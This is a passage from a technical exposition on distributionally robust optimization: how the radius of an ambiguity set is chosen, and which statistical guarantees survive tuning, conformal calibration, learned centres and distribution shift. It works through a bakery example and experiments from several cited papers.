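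A user can't check whether the sample is large enough, because both $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ depend on $P_0$. For neural networks, Le and Malick prove that a suitable $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ exists but don't give its value. In that case, the theorem shows that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ suffices for large enough $n$, but it doesn't give the multiple of $n^{-1/2}$ to use or the sample size required.

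## How the set is chosen in practice, and which guarantee remains

The radii in these theorems depend on constants of the unknown distribution, so most users try several values on data or just fix one. A tuned radius often gives a good model, but the worst-case loss is then no longer a bound with a known confidence level. Held-out data can provide such a bound in other ways, and several recent methods use this data to rebuild the ambiguity set.

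### Common ways to set the radius

With a holdout set, the user solves the DRO problem on perhaps 80 per cent of the data for each radius on a list, and keeps the radius whose model has the lowest average loss on the remaining 20 per cent. Cross-validation repeats this over several splits and combines the results.

The bootstrap draws new samples from the data with replacement, to imitate collecting fresh samples. It can be used to choose a radius for which the worst-case loss is a reliable upper bound, rather than the radius that gives the lowest loss. For each resample and candidate radius, the user compares the worst-case loss with the average loss on the points that the resample left out. The user then picks the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss was higher in, say, 95 per cent of resamples. Wasserstein profile inference, described earlier, derives a radius from a limit theorem.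 Users often set a fixed radius when it represents a shift, as when a baker believes that demand will change by at most two loaves a day.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested such rules in the 2018 journal version of their paper. They simulated an investor who divides money among ten assets after seeing a sample of past returns. As the radius grew from zero, the loss on fresh data fell and then rose, while the worst-case loss bounded the true loss in a growing share of simulations. That share came close to 1 near the radius with the lowest loss on fresh data. They saw this pattern throughout their simulations but could not prove it.

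### Why a tuned radius does not inherit the guarantee

Despite this pattern, tuning for low loss does not always give a reliable bound, and the bakery is a counterexample. As shown earlier, when demand has no cap, the radius of a 1-Wasserstein ball does not change the bakery's decision, so every radius has the same validation loss and the choice is arbitrary. If the bakery picks radius zero, the bound is the average training loss of one loaf, but the true loss could be two.

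This tie also occurs in experiments. Guo (2026) simulated newsvendor problems with several demand distributions and sample sizes in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*. In all 100 validation settings, the seven candidate radii led to the same order quantity, although they gave different bounds.

Even when the radius affects the decision, tuning can fail in the samples where a large radius is most needed. Suppose busy days are rare and neither the training data nor the validation data contain one. Guarding against busy days then brings no benefit in validation, so tuning favours a small radius. The containment theorem requires a rule that covers such unlucky samples often enough, and a low average validation loss is no evidence that the rule does so.

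Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for any fixed radius, the worst-case calculation remains correct for every distribution inside the ball. If the radius is chosen heuristically, however, the high-probability guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows.

### What a separate test sample can certify

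Suppose the user sets aside $n$ data points, and neither trains on them nor uses them to choose the radius. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$R_{P_0}(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \text{average test loss}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\eta.$$

With 1,000 test points and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.039. It doesn't depend on the ambiguity set, the dimension of the data or the richness of the model class. If the user compares 20 radii on the same test sample and keeps the best, $\log(1/\eta)$ becomes $\log(20/\eta)$ and the margin rises to 0.055.

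This is usually a better way to bound the loss of one finished model than relying on containment. DRO is used to find the model, and the test sample provides the guarantee. Some data must be withheld from training, and the loss must have a known range. The guarantee covers only data from the distribution that produced the test sample.

### Conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO on the same task

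Conformal prediction also relies on held-out data, but it bounds individual errors instead of an average loss. For an image classifier, the error score of a labelled image can be 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The user computes this score for $n$ calibration images and sets a threshold above most of the scores. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

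Long and colleagues compare this method with DRO on a common goal. The threshold should cover at least a share $1-\delta$ of new cases, and it should do so with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the calibration sample. Write $\hat q(p)$ for the value below which a share $p$ of the calibration scores lies. The two thresholds are

$$\text{conformal: }\ \hat q\Big(1-\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}\Big),\qquad\qquad \text{DRO: }\ \hat q(1-\delta)+r.$$

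With 1,000 calibration images and $\delta=\eta=0.1$, the conformal rule replaces the 90 per cent quantile with the 93.4 per cent quantile. A variant that uses exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality needs a smaller correction. Either rule works for any distribution, as long as calibration and test data are independent draws from it.

The DRO rule keeps the 90 per cent quantile and adds the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any part of the probability may move. If no score moves by more than $r$, no quantile does either, so the threshold is valid whenever the ball contains the true distribution of scores. A radius that ensures this with probability $1-\eta$ is

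$$r=\frac1{f_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where $f_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the density of the scores over their whole range. Users rarely know that bound. If the scores span the range from 0 to 1, $f_{\min}$ cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives a radius of at least 0.039. The experiment used radii of 0.02 and 0.03, which are design choices without a certificate.

Long and colleagues split the ImageNet validation images at random 1,000 times, into 1,000 calibration and 49,000 test images, and applied each rule to a standard classifier with 1,000 labels:

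| Rule | Splits with at least 90 per cent coverage | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 90 per cent quantile | 54.7% | 1.8 |
| Conformal, exact binomial | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | 100% | 2.7 |
| DRO, radius 0.02 | 90.6% | 2.3 |
| DRO, radius 0.03 | 96.5% | 63.1 |

The plain quantile, the usual conformal rule, covers 90 per cent of cases on average over calibration samples, but coverage is below 90 per cent for about half of those samples. The last row has a large average set size because in 6 per cent of splits the added radius pushed the threshold above 1, so the prediction set contained all 1,000 labels. In the other splits the set averaged 3.0 labels.

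Both DRO radii reached the target, but the researchers could see this only because they repeated the experiment 1,000 times with plenty of labelled images, which a user with one calibration sample cannot do. The right radius also varies a lot with the distribution of scores. In simulations with normal, exponential and uniform scores, the radii that met the target at every sample size shown were in the ratio 4 to 6 to 1.

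DRO has advantages here. At $\delta=0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the exact conformal rule needs at least 29 calibration points and the Hoeffding rule needs at least 170. With fewer points, they return an infinite threshold, whereas the DRO threshold is always finite. With 1,000 exponential scores, the Hoeffding rule overshot the true quantile by 22 per cent and a tuned DRO radius overshot it by 8 per cent. When the score has no upper limit, adding a radius can't make the rule accept every answer. In a test of predicting cars' positions six seconds ahead, the Hoeffding rule and DRO with a radius of 3 metres both met the target, with regions of radius 26.8 and 26.9 metres.

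### Corrupted images and the shift budget

Once the images change, it is no longer safe to assume that they are independent draws from one distribution. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested on images with added noise, motion blur or fog, at five levels of severity. Under noise, the average coverage of the plain quantile fell from 87 per cent at the mildest level to 50 per cent at the most severe.

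They allow for the change with a shift budget of two numbers. Every score may move by up to $s$, and in addition a share $\kappa$ of the cases may change arbitrarily. The corrected conformal threshold is

$$\hat q\Big(1-\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}+\kappa\Big)+s.$$

If the real shift stays within the budget, the original guarantee holds for the corrupted images. As before, the condition is that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution, but the set is now built around the distribution of clean scores.

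The main tests used $s=0.002$ and $\kappa=0.02$. With mild motion blur, the plain quantile reached 90 per cent coverage in only 1.5 per cent of 200 trials. The corrected threshold reached it in all 200, and the median prediction set grew from 1.8 to 6.8 labels. A DRO version with the same budget and an added radius of 0.02 reached 90 per cent coverage in 98 per cent of trials, but in 34 per cent of trials its prediction set contained every label.

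The corrected conformal threshold kept its guarantee for all three corruptions at the two mildest levels and lost it as severity increased. At the second level, this budget was only just large enough for noise and blur, while even the smallest budget tested was enough for fog. A larger budget can handle a stronger shift, but it also enlarges the prediction sets, which grew steeply with $s$ and more slowly with $\kappa$. With 1,000 calibration images, $\kappa$ cannot usefully exceed about 0.065, because beyond that the formula requires a quantile above the largest observed score and every label enters the set.

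The researchers chose the budget so that a related method reached 90 per cent coverage at the mildest severity. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it requires labelled images from the corrupted distribution. Someone who has only clean images must guess the budget. Long and colleagues list estimating the budget from data, while accounting for estimation error, as an open problem.

### Learning both the centre and the radius

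One can also apply conformal prediction to the distance between distributions. Guo observes that the containment theorem holds for any centre, not only the empirical distribution, if the radius covers the centre's distance from $P_0$ with the desired probability. A good forecasting model might provide a centre closer to $P_0$ and therefore allow a smaller ball.

The method needs many related tasks, each with its own sample and distribution. A forecasting model turns the sample into a centre, and a second model predicts the distance from that centre to the true distribution, using features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. On $T$ further tasks, the user subtracts the predicted distance from the true one and sorts the differences in increasing order. The radius for a new task is its predicted distance plus the difference at position $\lceil (T+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$.

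The ball then contains the new task's distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$, provided that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee has no unknown constants, but computing the differences requires the true distance in every calibration task. Those distances can be computed in simulations, where the distributions are known. With real data, the user needs an observable substitute that is at least as large as the true distance, either always or with known probability. Calibration tasks could come from repeated environments.

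The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. On 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems with a target of 95 per cent, the calibrated balls contained the true demand distribution 95.5 per cent of the time, but the rate ranged from 84.4 to 98.3 per cent across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. Balls with the predicted radius and no conformal correction contained it 95.6 per cent of the time, so in this experiment the correction provided a guarantee without measurably increasing coverage.

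The learned centre did not improve decisions either. Its excess loss over the best order averaged 1.22, against 0.68 for a ball around the empirical distribution with a bootstrap radius. The bootstrap ball was smaller, with an average radius of 6.5 instead of 10.0, but it contained the true distribution only 91.1 per cent of the time.

Guo also simulated an investor with five assets and 25 past returns:

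| Centre and radius | Estimated containment | Average radius | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, bootstrap | 0% | 0.029 | 100% |
| Learned, uncorrected | 80.9% | 0.130 | 100% |
| Learned, conformal | 95.3% | 0.138 | 100% |
| Learned, fixed | 100% | 1.119 | 100% |

By this estimate, the bootstrap ball never contained the true distribution, yet its worst-case loss was always a valid bound. The excess losses were almost identical across all four rows, so raising the estimated containment from zero to 95 per cent brought this investor no detectable benefit. The containment rates are rough because the experiment approximated the Wasserstein distance on 64 points. In a small check against exact values, the approximation was off by about 25 per cent on average in the cases that converged.

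On real returns, the calibration step failed because it had too few tasks. The backtest rebalanced portfolios of 49 US industries 216 times between 2007 and 2025, with 12 past calibration tasks each time. For 95 per cent confidence, the rule requires the 13th smallest difference, but there were only 12, so the radius was infinite. A finite radius requires at least 19 tasks. Guo instead used a radius with a safety margin but no finite-sample guarantee. The resulting bound held against later returns in 91.7 per cent of months, compared with 80.6 per cent for the bootstrap ball. The ranges of plausible returns for the competing methods overlapped.

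A learned centre can also fail when its model is wrong. In another simulation, a neural network predicted the distribution from side information, and the conformal correction was based on the network's errors on tasks where it worked. The calibrated ball contained the true distribution in an estimated 94.7 per cent of cases under familiar conditions, but only 19.4 per cent when Guo deliberately made the model unsuitable. A ball calibrated in the same way around the empirical distribution still reached 68.9 per cent with the unsuitable model.

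### Diagnostic transport

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct a forecasting model within a single problem instead of across many tasks. Their method uses an existing model that predicts the full distribution of a numerical outcome from its context, and a separate set of observed contexts and outcomes.

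Suppose the bakery's model predicts that demand on a rainy day is spread evenly between 0 and 20 loaves. If the model were right, demand would be below 10 on half of rainy days. In the held-out records, it is below 10 on 80 per cent of them. The method converts each observed demand into the model's predicted probability of that demand or less, and estimates how these probabilities are distributed in each context. For a correct model, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

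Let $F_x$ be the model's cumulative distribution in context $x$, and $G_x$ the cumulative distribution of those probabilities. The correction moves a predicted outcome $y$ to

$$T_x(y)=F_x^{-1}\big(G_x^{-1}(F_x(y))\big).$$

If the rainy-day demands below 10 are spread evenly, the correction moves the predicted median from 10 loaves to 6.25. Zhou and colleagues apply the correction to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the original forecast, not only the forecast itself, so the set changes shape as well as position.

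For outcomes in an interval of length $\Delta$, the corrected set contains the true conditional distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the radius is

$$r=\Delta\left(e+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{2M}}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the number of random scenarios that represent the forecast in the computation, and $e$ bounds the largest error in the estimate of $G_x$ with probability at least $1-\eta/2$. The theorem assumes continuous distributions and independent held-out cases from the population of interest.

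The difficult part is $e$. One construction in the paper averages over held-out cases with a similar context. With 50 such cases and $\eta=0.1$, random error alone contributes 0.19 to $e$. For power outages of 0 to 48 hours and 1,000 scenarios, this makes the radius more than 11 hours. The radius must also allow for differences between the 50 contexts and the current one, which requires a known limit on how quickly the true distribution changes with context.

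Zhou and colleagues also propose a bootstrap estimate of $e$. They call the resulting radius a practical proxy, because resampling measures how much the estimate of $G_x$ fluctuates but can miss a systematic error in it. In their experiments, they instead tune the radius on validation data so that the bound covers the realised losses 90 per cent of the time. They note that this is a different event from the set containing the whole distribution.

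The experiments therefore give evidence about the quality of the decisions. In four simulated settings, the original model had the wrong location, spread or tail. When only the location was wrong, retraining the model on the new data eventually did about as well as diagnostic transport. In the other three settings, retraining could not correct the model's form, and diagnostic transport led to lower excess losses. A second test used outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis, with a model fitted to data from 2014 to 2016 and monthly decisions from 2017 on. Over most of that period, the corrected sets gave lower and steadier excess losses than Wasserstein balls around either the original model or a regularly retrained one.

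If even the best model of a given form is at distance $D$ from the true distribution, a Wasserstein ball around the retrained model needs a radius of about $D$ or more to contain that distribution, however much data arrive. Diagnostic transport has an advantage over retraining because its correction is not limited to that form, so it can remove this minimum radius.

### Sets shaped by generative models

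A Wasserstein ball around a set of photographs contains many distributions of images that no camera would produce. Training against them can make a model needlessly cautious. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, try to exclude such distributions by admitting only those that a generative model can produce. The generative model can be a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step.

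Write $P_w$ for the distribution that the generative model produces with parameters $w$. Its reconstruction loss $J(w)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters recovers data from the nominal distribution after the addition of noise. The ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal P=\{P_w:\ J(w)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Wen and Yang prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the nominal distribution from $P_w$ is at most $J(w)$ plus terms that do not depend on $w$. The divergence has the same direction as in the likelihood ball, so distributions in the set can put probability on data that did not occur in training.

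Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. The algorithm adjusts the generator to increase the predictor's loss, with a penalty that rises whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds $\varepsilon$. It then draws a dataset from the generator and trains the predictor on it.

The divergence bound limits how far members of the set can lie from the nominal distribution. It does not guarantee that the deployment distribution is a member, because the network may be unable to produce that distribution even if it is close to the nominal one. To address this, Wen and Yang assume that for every possible test distribution, some choice of parameters produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. The error from the generator's limited range is then at most $\Gamma$ times the slope of the loss, much as in the shortfall inequality. But $\Gamma$ is unknown unless one knows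 the possible test distributions, and its definition does not require those parameters to satisfy $J(w)\le\varepsilon$, so the only parameters that imitate the deployment data may be ones the constraint excludes.

In the main experiment, Wen and Yang trained the predictor to forecast electricity data using two years of Californian records, then tested it on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Their method had the lowest error on all 14, with an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0230 for the best competing robust method and 0.0450 for ordinary training.

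These large gains on real shifts suggest that the generated distributions prepared the predictor for conditions it had not seen, but they don't show that the set contained any of the 14 test distributions. Distance from the training data also didn't reliably predict the error. The 2021 Queensland data were the farthest from the training data, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.31, and the error on them was 0.019. The 2023 Queensland data were closer, at 0.20, but the error on them was the highest, at 0.051.

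## When deployment data come from a different distribution

No amount of training data can show that an ambiguity set contains the deployment distribution $Q$. The radius is therefore an assumption about how much conditions will change, and the user must base it on information from outside the training sample. Even a well-chosen radius may give a valid bound on the loss without improving the model.

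### Why more training data cannot settle containment

A bakery with ten years of sales records could be about to see demand rise by four loaves a day, fall by two, or stay the same. The probability of any particular set of records depends only on $P_0$, so it is the same in all three cases. More records therefore don't help determine which case will occur.

Suppose a rule builds an ambiguity set from the training sample, and the set contains the deployment distribution $Q$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, whatever $Q$ is. Fix a model $\theta$ and let $z^*$ be the data point on which its loss is highest. $Q$ could put all its probability on $z^*$. Because the rule uses no information about $Q$, the set must include this distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$, even when the actual $Q$ is different. Whenever the set includes it, the worst-case loss of $\theta$ equals its maximum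 loss, so the bound is useless. This holds for every sample size.

For the bakery with demand capped at 50 loaves, such a rule must usually allow for a demand of 50 every day. A 1-Wasserstein ball around the four-day record includes that distribution only if its radius is at least 39 loaves, and at that radius its bound no longer depends on the record.

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift "hopeless" from training data alone. They state this in their introduction without proof, but the argument above proves it for containment. A useful guarantee requires ruling out some deployment distributions in advance, for example by choosing a radius.

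### Knowing an average of the deployment data

The method that Sutter and colleagues propose needs partial information about $Q$. The user must know that certain averages under $Q$ fall within a given range:

$$Q\in\Pi=\{P:\ \mathbb E_P[\psi(z)]\in E\}.$$

Their main example is a study of heart disease in which most participants are older men. The researchers can't sample from the general population, but they may know that its average age is between 40 and 45. Here $\psi(z)$ is a person's age and $E$ is that interval.

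Many distributions have an average age in this range. The method picks the one closest to the data-generating distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$P^f=\arg\min_{P\in\Pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

and treats it as the deployment distribution. For a finite sample, this projection reweights the training points, with weights proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\psi(z_i))$ for a suitable vector $\lambda$.

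Suppose the baker learns that average demand will rise from 11 to 12 loaves. The projection raises the weight of the busy day from 1/4 to 1/2, so demand is 10 or 14 loaves with equal probability, and every order from 10 to 14 loaves has an expected loss of 2. But the projected distribution can be wrong even when the average is right. If one extra customer came every day, average demand would also be 12, but demand would be 11 loaves on three days out of four and 15 on the fourth. Baking 11 loaves would then have an expected loss of 1, and baking 14 would have an expected loss of 2.5. If the office block raises average demand to 15, no projection exists, because no reweighting of days with 10 and 14 customers has an average of 15.

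DRO enters the method to handle sampling error in the projection. The ambiguity set contains the members of $\Pi$ within a Kullback-Leibler radius $r$ of the projected sample. If $J_n$ is the optimal worst-case loss, then

$$\Pr\big(R_{P^f}(\hat\theta)>J_n\big)\ \le\ e^{-rn+o(n)}.$$

This guarantee applies to the loss under $P^f$. It also holds in deployment if $Q = P^f$, a much stronger condition than $Q\in\Pi$.

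Sutter and colleagues justify the projection with a limit theorem. If many independent draws from $P_0$ happen to have an average in $E$, each of them is distributed approximately like $P^f$. This justification makes sense when the deployment group is an unusual sample from the same source, but it gives no reason to expect $P^f$ when the source itself has changed.

They also prove that any $Q$ with a density relative to $P_0$ is the projection for some choice of $\psi$, namely the logarithm of that density. Using this result requires knowing the density, which is possible in some problems, such as off-policy evaluation, where one estimates the cost of a new decision policy from data that an old policy produced. A user who knows both policies and how the system responds to actions can compute how often each policy takes each action in each state, so only the costs are unknown.

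In one test, the researchers drew 20 training patients from the oldest fifth of the men in a heart disease dataset of 303 people. They also gave the method the average of every variable over the full dataset, including the diagnosis, to within 0.001. At some radii, the method classified patients about as well as a logistic regression trained on the full dataset. The result shows how much a few averages can help, but a clinic would rarely know the share of sick people in its future population so precisely.

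### Bounds with a vanishing radius

The guarantees for sampling error usually let the radius shrink as data accumulate. Li objects that this limits DRO to preventing overfitting. As the nominal distribution approaches $P_0$ and the ball around it shrinks, a $Q$ at a fixed distance from $P_0$ eventually falls outside the ball.

If the radius is $10/\sqrt n$ loaves, for instance, the bakery's ball has a radius of 5 after four days, which is enough to cover the four extra customers from the office block. After a year of records, the bakery is more certain about past demand, but the radius has shrunk to about 0.5 and the set no longer includes the new demand.

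Azizian and colleagues show how much shift a given radius covers. Under their assumptions, with high probability the worst-case loss bounds $R_Q(\theta)$ for every model and for every $Q$ with

$$W_2(P_0,Q)^2\ \le\ r\,(r-\rho_n),$$

where $\rho_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Suppose $\rho_n=1/\sqrt n$. A radius of $2\rho_n$ covers shifts of up to 0.014 with 10,000 data points and up to 0.0014 with a million. A fixed radius of 0.5 covers shifts of up to 0.495 with 10,000 points and almost 0.5 with a million. The theorem allows such a radius only if it is below roughly half the critical radius.

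In Le and Malick's argument, the part of the transport budget not needed for sampling error also covers distribution shift. More data leave more of the budget for shift, but the set can't cover a shift larger than the total budget the user chose.

### Bounds on the excess loss under shift

The results of Azizian and colleagues bound the loss itself, whereas Li bounds the excess loss under $Q$. Write $J_0=\min_\theta R_{P_0}(\theta)$ and $J_Q=\min_\theta R_Q(\theta)$ for the lowest achievable losses in the two environments. Assume that the data are bounded, that losses lie between 0 and $M$, and that no loss has a slope above $L$. For ERM, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

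$$R_Q(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}})-J_Q\ \le\ L\,W_1(P_0,Q)+\big[J_0-J_Q\big]+\frac{24\,C}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ measures the richness of the model class. For DRO over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $r$,

$$R_Q(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}})-J_Q\ \le\ L\min_{P:\,W_1(P,P_0)\le r}W_1(P,Q)+\Lambda_r+\big[J_0-J_Q\big]+\text{sampling error}.$$

The minimum in the DRO bound is the distance from $Q$ to the ball around $P_0$, as in the shortfall inequality. If $Q$ lies at distance $D$ from $P_0$, this minimum is $D-r$ when the radius $r$ is less than $D$, and zero otherwise.

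The price of robustness, $\Lambda_r$, concerns $\theta^*$, the best model under $P_0$:

$$\Lambda_r=\max_{P:\,W_1(P,P_0)\le r}R_P(\theta^*)-R_{P_0}(\theta^*).$$

It measures how much the worst-case loss of $\theta^*$ over the ball exceeds its loss under $P_0$. When this gap is large, DRO may reject $\theta^*$ for a model with a higher loss under $P_0$.

Both bounds include the environment gap, $J_0-J_Q$, which compares the difficulty of the two environments and is negative when the new one is harder. If the four-day record described demand exactly, the bakery's lowest achievable loss would be 1. If advance orders then fixed demand at 12 loaves a day, that loss would fall to zero and the gap would be 1. Adding $J_Q$ to both sides of either bound replaces the gap with $J_0$ and gives a bound on the loss itself.

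The sampling error is the only term that more training data reduce. If $C$ and $M$ are both 1 and $\eta$ is 0.05, it is about 0.27 for ERM with 10,000 data points and 0.027 with a million. The corresponding term for DRO is also of order $n^{-1/2}$, because the proof doesn't require the ball around the sample to contain $P_0$.

### How the radius trades distance against price

Suppose the steepest slope in the model class is $L=2$, the best training-environment model $\theta^*$ has a slope of 0.5, and the deployment distribution is at distance 1. If the data space is wide enough for the loss to keep rising at that slope, the two terms that depend on the radius are as follows.

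| Radius | Distance term | Price of robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The sum is lowest when the radius equals $D$, the distance of the shift, and this is true in general. Increasing the radius by a small amount $s$ lowers the distance term by $Ls$ until the ball reaches $Q$. It raises the worst-case expected loss over the ball by at most $Ls$, since every distribution in the larger ball is within $s$ of the smaller one. The bound therefore never gets worse as the ball grows to reach $Q$, and growing it further doesn't improve the bound. However, $D$ can't be determined from the training data.

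The table makes DRO look better relative to ERM than it may be. If $Q$ is at distance 1, the definition of the price already implies that

$$R_Q(\theta^*)\ \le\ J_0+\Lambda_1.$$

With unlimited data, ERM normally approaches $\theta^*$ if there is only one best model. In the limit it satisfies the same bound as DRO with the ideal radius, and nobody has to know that radius. The general ERM bound is four times as high here because it covers the case where ERM picks the most sensitive model in the class. DRO can have a real advantage when several models do almost equally well on the training data and some are much less sensitive to a shift than others.

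### Containing the shift without changing the model

Li gives an example with loss $|1-xz|$, where the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Every training point is $z=1$, so there is no sampling error. ERM picks $x=1$, which has zero loss on the training data.

For DRO, the worst distribution in a ball of radius $r$ moves the data downwards by $r$ on average. The worst-case loss of $x$ is

$$1-x+xr\ =\ 1-x(1-r).$$

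For any radius below 1, this falls as $x$ rises, so DRO also picks $x=1$. Its worst-case loss there is $r$.

Now let every deployment point equal some other value $a$. The shift has size $|a-1|$, and the loss of $x=1$ is also $|a-1|$. With a radius of 0.5, the bounds on the excess loss are:

| $a$ | In the set? | Loss of both models | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss | ERM bound | DRO bound |
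|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The DRO bound is never below the ERM bound, because it adds a term equal to $r$, which cancels any reduction the ball makes in the distance term. At $a=1.4$, the uncertainty set contains the deployment distribution, so the distance term is zero, but DRO still selects the same model as ERM, and its loss is still 0.4. Choosing $x=1/1.4$ would reduce the loss to zero, but neither method's objective favors that choice.

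The ambiguity set did provide a useful bound here. The worst-case loss of 0.5 bounds the loss for every $a$ between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas the average training loss is zero. But a user can compute such a bound for any model after training, including one trained by ERM. DRO finds the model with the lowest bound, and in this example ERM had already found it.

With a radius above 1, DRO instead picks $x=0$, whose loss is 1 for every value of $z$. This lowers the loss from 2 to 1 at $a=3$ but raises it from 0.4 to 1 at $a=1.4$, although the set contains the deployment distribution in both cases.

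*Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) notes that arguments for DRO under shift usually rest on the worst-case loss bounding the true loss, but this bound doesn't show that the DRO solution has lower excess loss than an alternative.

### A radius from domain knowledge

The most direct way to choose a radius is to use knowledge of how much conditions can change. Li considers a user who knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and Li sets $r=W_1(P_0,Q)$. A ball of that radius around $P_0$ contains $Q$, but a ball around the empirical distribution may need a larger radius to allow for sampling error.

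Li tests this rule on a newsvendor with two products. An unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball would lead to the same orders as ERM, so Li restricts the set to normal distributions with a known covariance and a shifted mean. Each missing unit costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each leftover unit costs 1. Li ran 500 simulations for each shift size, with the direction of the shift chosen at random. DRO ordered more of the product with the higher shortage cost. This greatly reduced losses when demand for that product rose, but could increase them when demand rose mainly for the other. As the shifts grew, DRO tended to have lower losses than ERM, though not in every direction.

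A user may instead know the direction of the shift but have to guess its size. In a second test, ten stores faced higher demand than in their training data, and each method set their initial stock. DRO generally cost less than ERM when the user's guess was too low, but when the guess was too high and initial stock was cheap compared with emergency orders, DRO's initial stock was so large that it cost much more than ERM. A larger guess makes the uncertainty set more likely to contain the true distribution, but it also raises the cost of robustness.

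Turning a known direction into a radius also throws information away. Suppose the baker knows that the offices will add between zero and four customers every day. A ball of radius 4 covers that increase, but it also covers a fall of four loaves a day, and it leaves the decision at 10 loaves. A set that contains only the upward shifts leads to a different choice:

| Loaves baked | Loss if demand stays the same | Loss if demand rises by four |
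|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | 2.5 | 2 |

Among whole numbers of loaves, 13 has the lowest worst-case loss. This robust decision is much better if the offices fill up and worse if they stay empty. Instead of assuming that a ball contains the true distribution, this example assumes that demand changes by the same amount every day, and only upwards.

### What unlabelled deployment data can show

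A hospital may have scans of its new patients months before it knows which of them were ill. Until then, it can compare the new scans with the training scans, but it has no labels for the new ones.

Any plan that transports labelled data points also transports their inputs, so if the distance between two data points is at least the distance between their inputs, the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is a lower bound on $W_1(P_0,Q)$. Unlabelled data can therefore show that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the labels may have changed as well.

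An upper limit needs an assumption about the labels. The usual one is covariate shift: the inputs change, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same. Suppose also that the label distribution moves by at most $K$ when the input moves by one unit. If the cost of moving a data point is the sum of the costs for its input and its label, then

$$W_1(P_0,Q)\ \le\ (1+K)\,W_1(\text{training inputs},\ \text{deployment inputs}).$$

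If next summer is five degrees warmer and demand for bread changes by at most half a loaf per degree, demand will change by at most 2.5 loaves. The limit of half a loaf per degree has to hold at temperatures the bakery has never recorded, so the bakery can't use past sales to confirm it.

Covariate shift alone is not enough to guarantee successful learning. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied classification with labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. They considered two further assumptions: that the inputs in both environments are similar, and that some classifier in the model class has low error in both. They proved that adding only one of these to covariate shift is still not enough for any algorithm that lacks labelled deployment data.

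*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that even under covariate shift, the learned classifier's error can exceed 1/2, which is worse than a coin toss, with probability above 1/2. The hospital can check whether the new patients' inputs are similar to the training inputs, but it needs labels from the new patients to check whether any single classifier would work well on both groups.

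A popular remedy is to give more weight to training points that resemble the deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and severely worsen it on another, even when the learner can't distinguish the two problems from the available data.

### Learning the set from several environments

Some users have data from many shops, hospitals or years, and want to make decisions for one they have not seen. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the distributions of the $M$ observed environments, $P_1,\dots,P_M$, and the deployment distribution $Q$ are independent draws from the same population of distributions. Under this assumption, the variation among the observed environments is evidence about how different the next one may be.

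The method represents each distribution $P_i$ by its average feature vector $\mu_i$, as in the maximum mean discrepancy. It looks for a small ball that encloses most of these vectors:

$$\min_{\mu_c,\,R,\,s\ge0}\ R^2+\frac1{M\nu}\sum_{i=1}^M s_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mu_i-\mu_c\|^2\le R^2+s_i.$$

The slack $s_i$ allows environment $i$ to lie outside the ball, with a penalty. The user chooses $\nu$ between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction $\nu$ of the observed environments lies outside. The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose average feature vector lies in the ball. The ball's centre and radius come from data.

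For a ball whose squared radius is larger by $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the observed environments,

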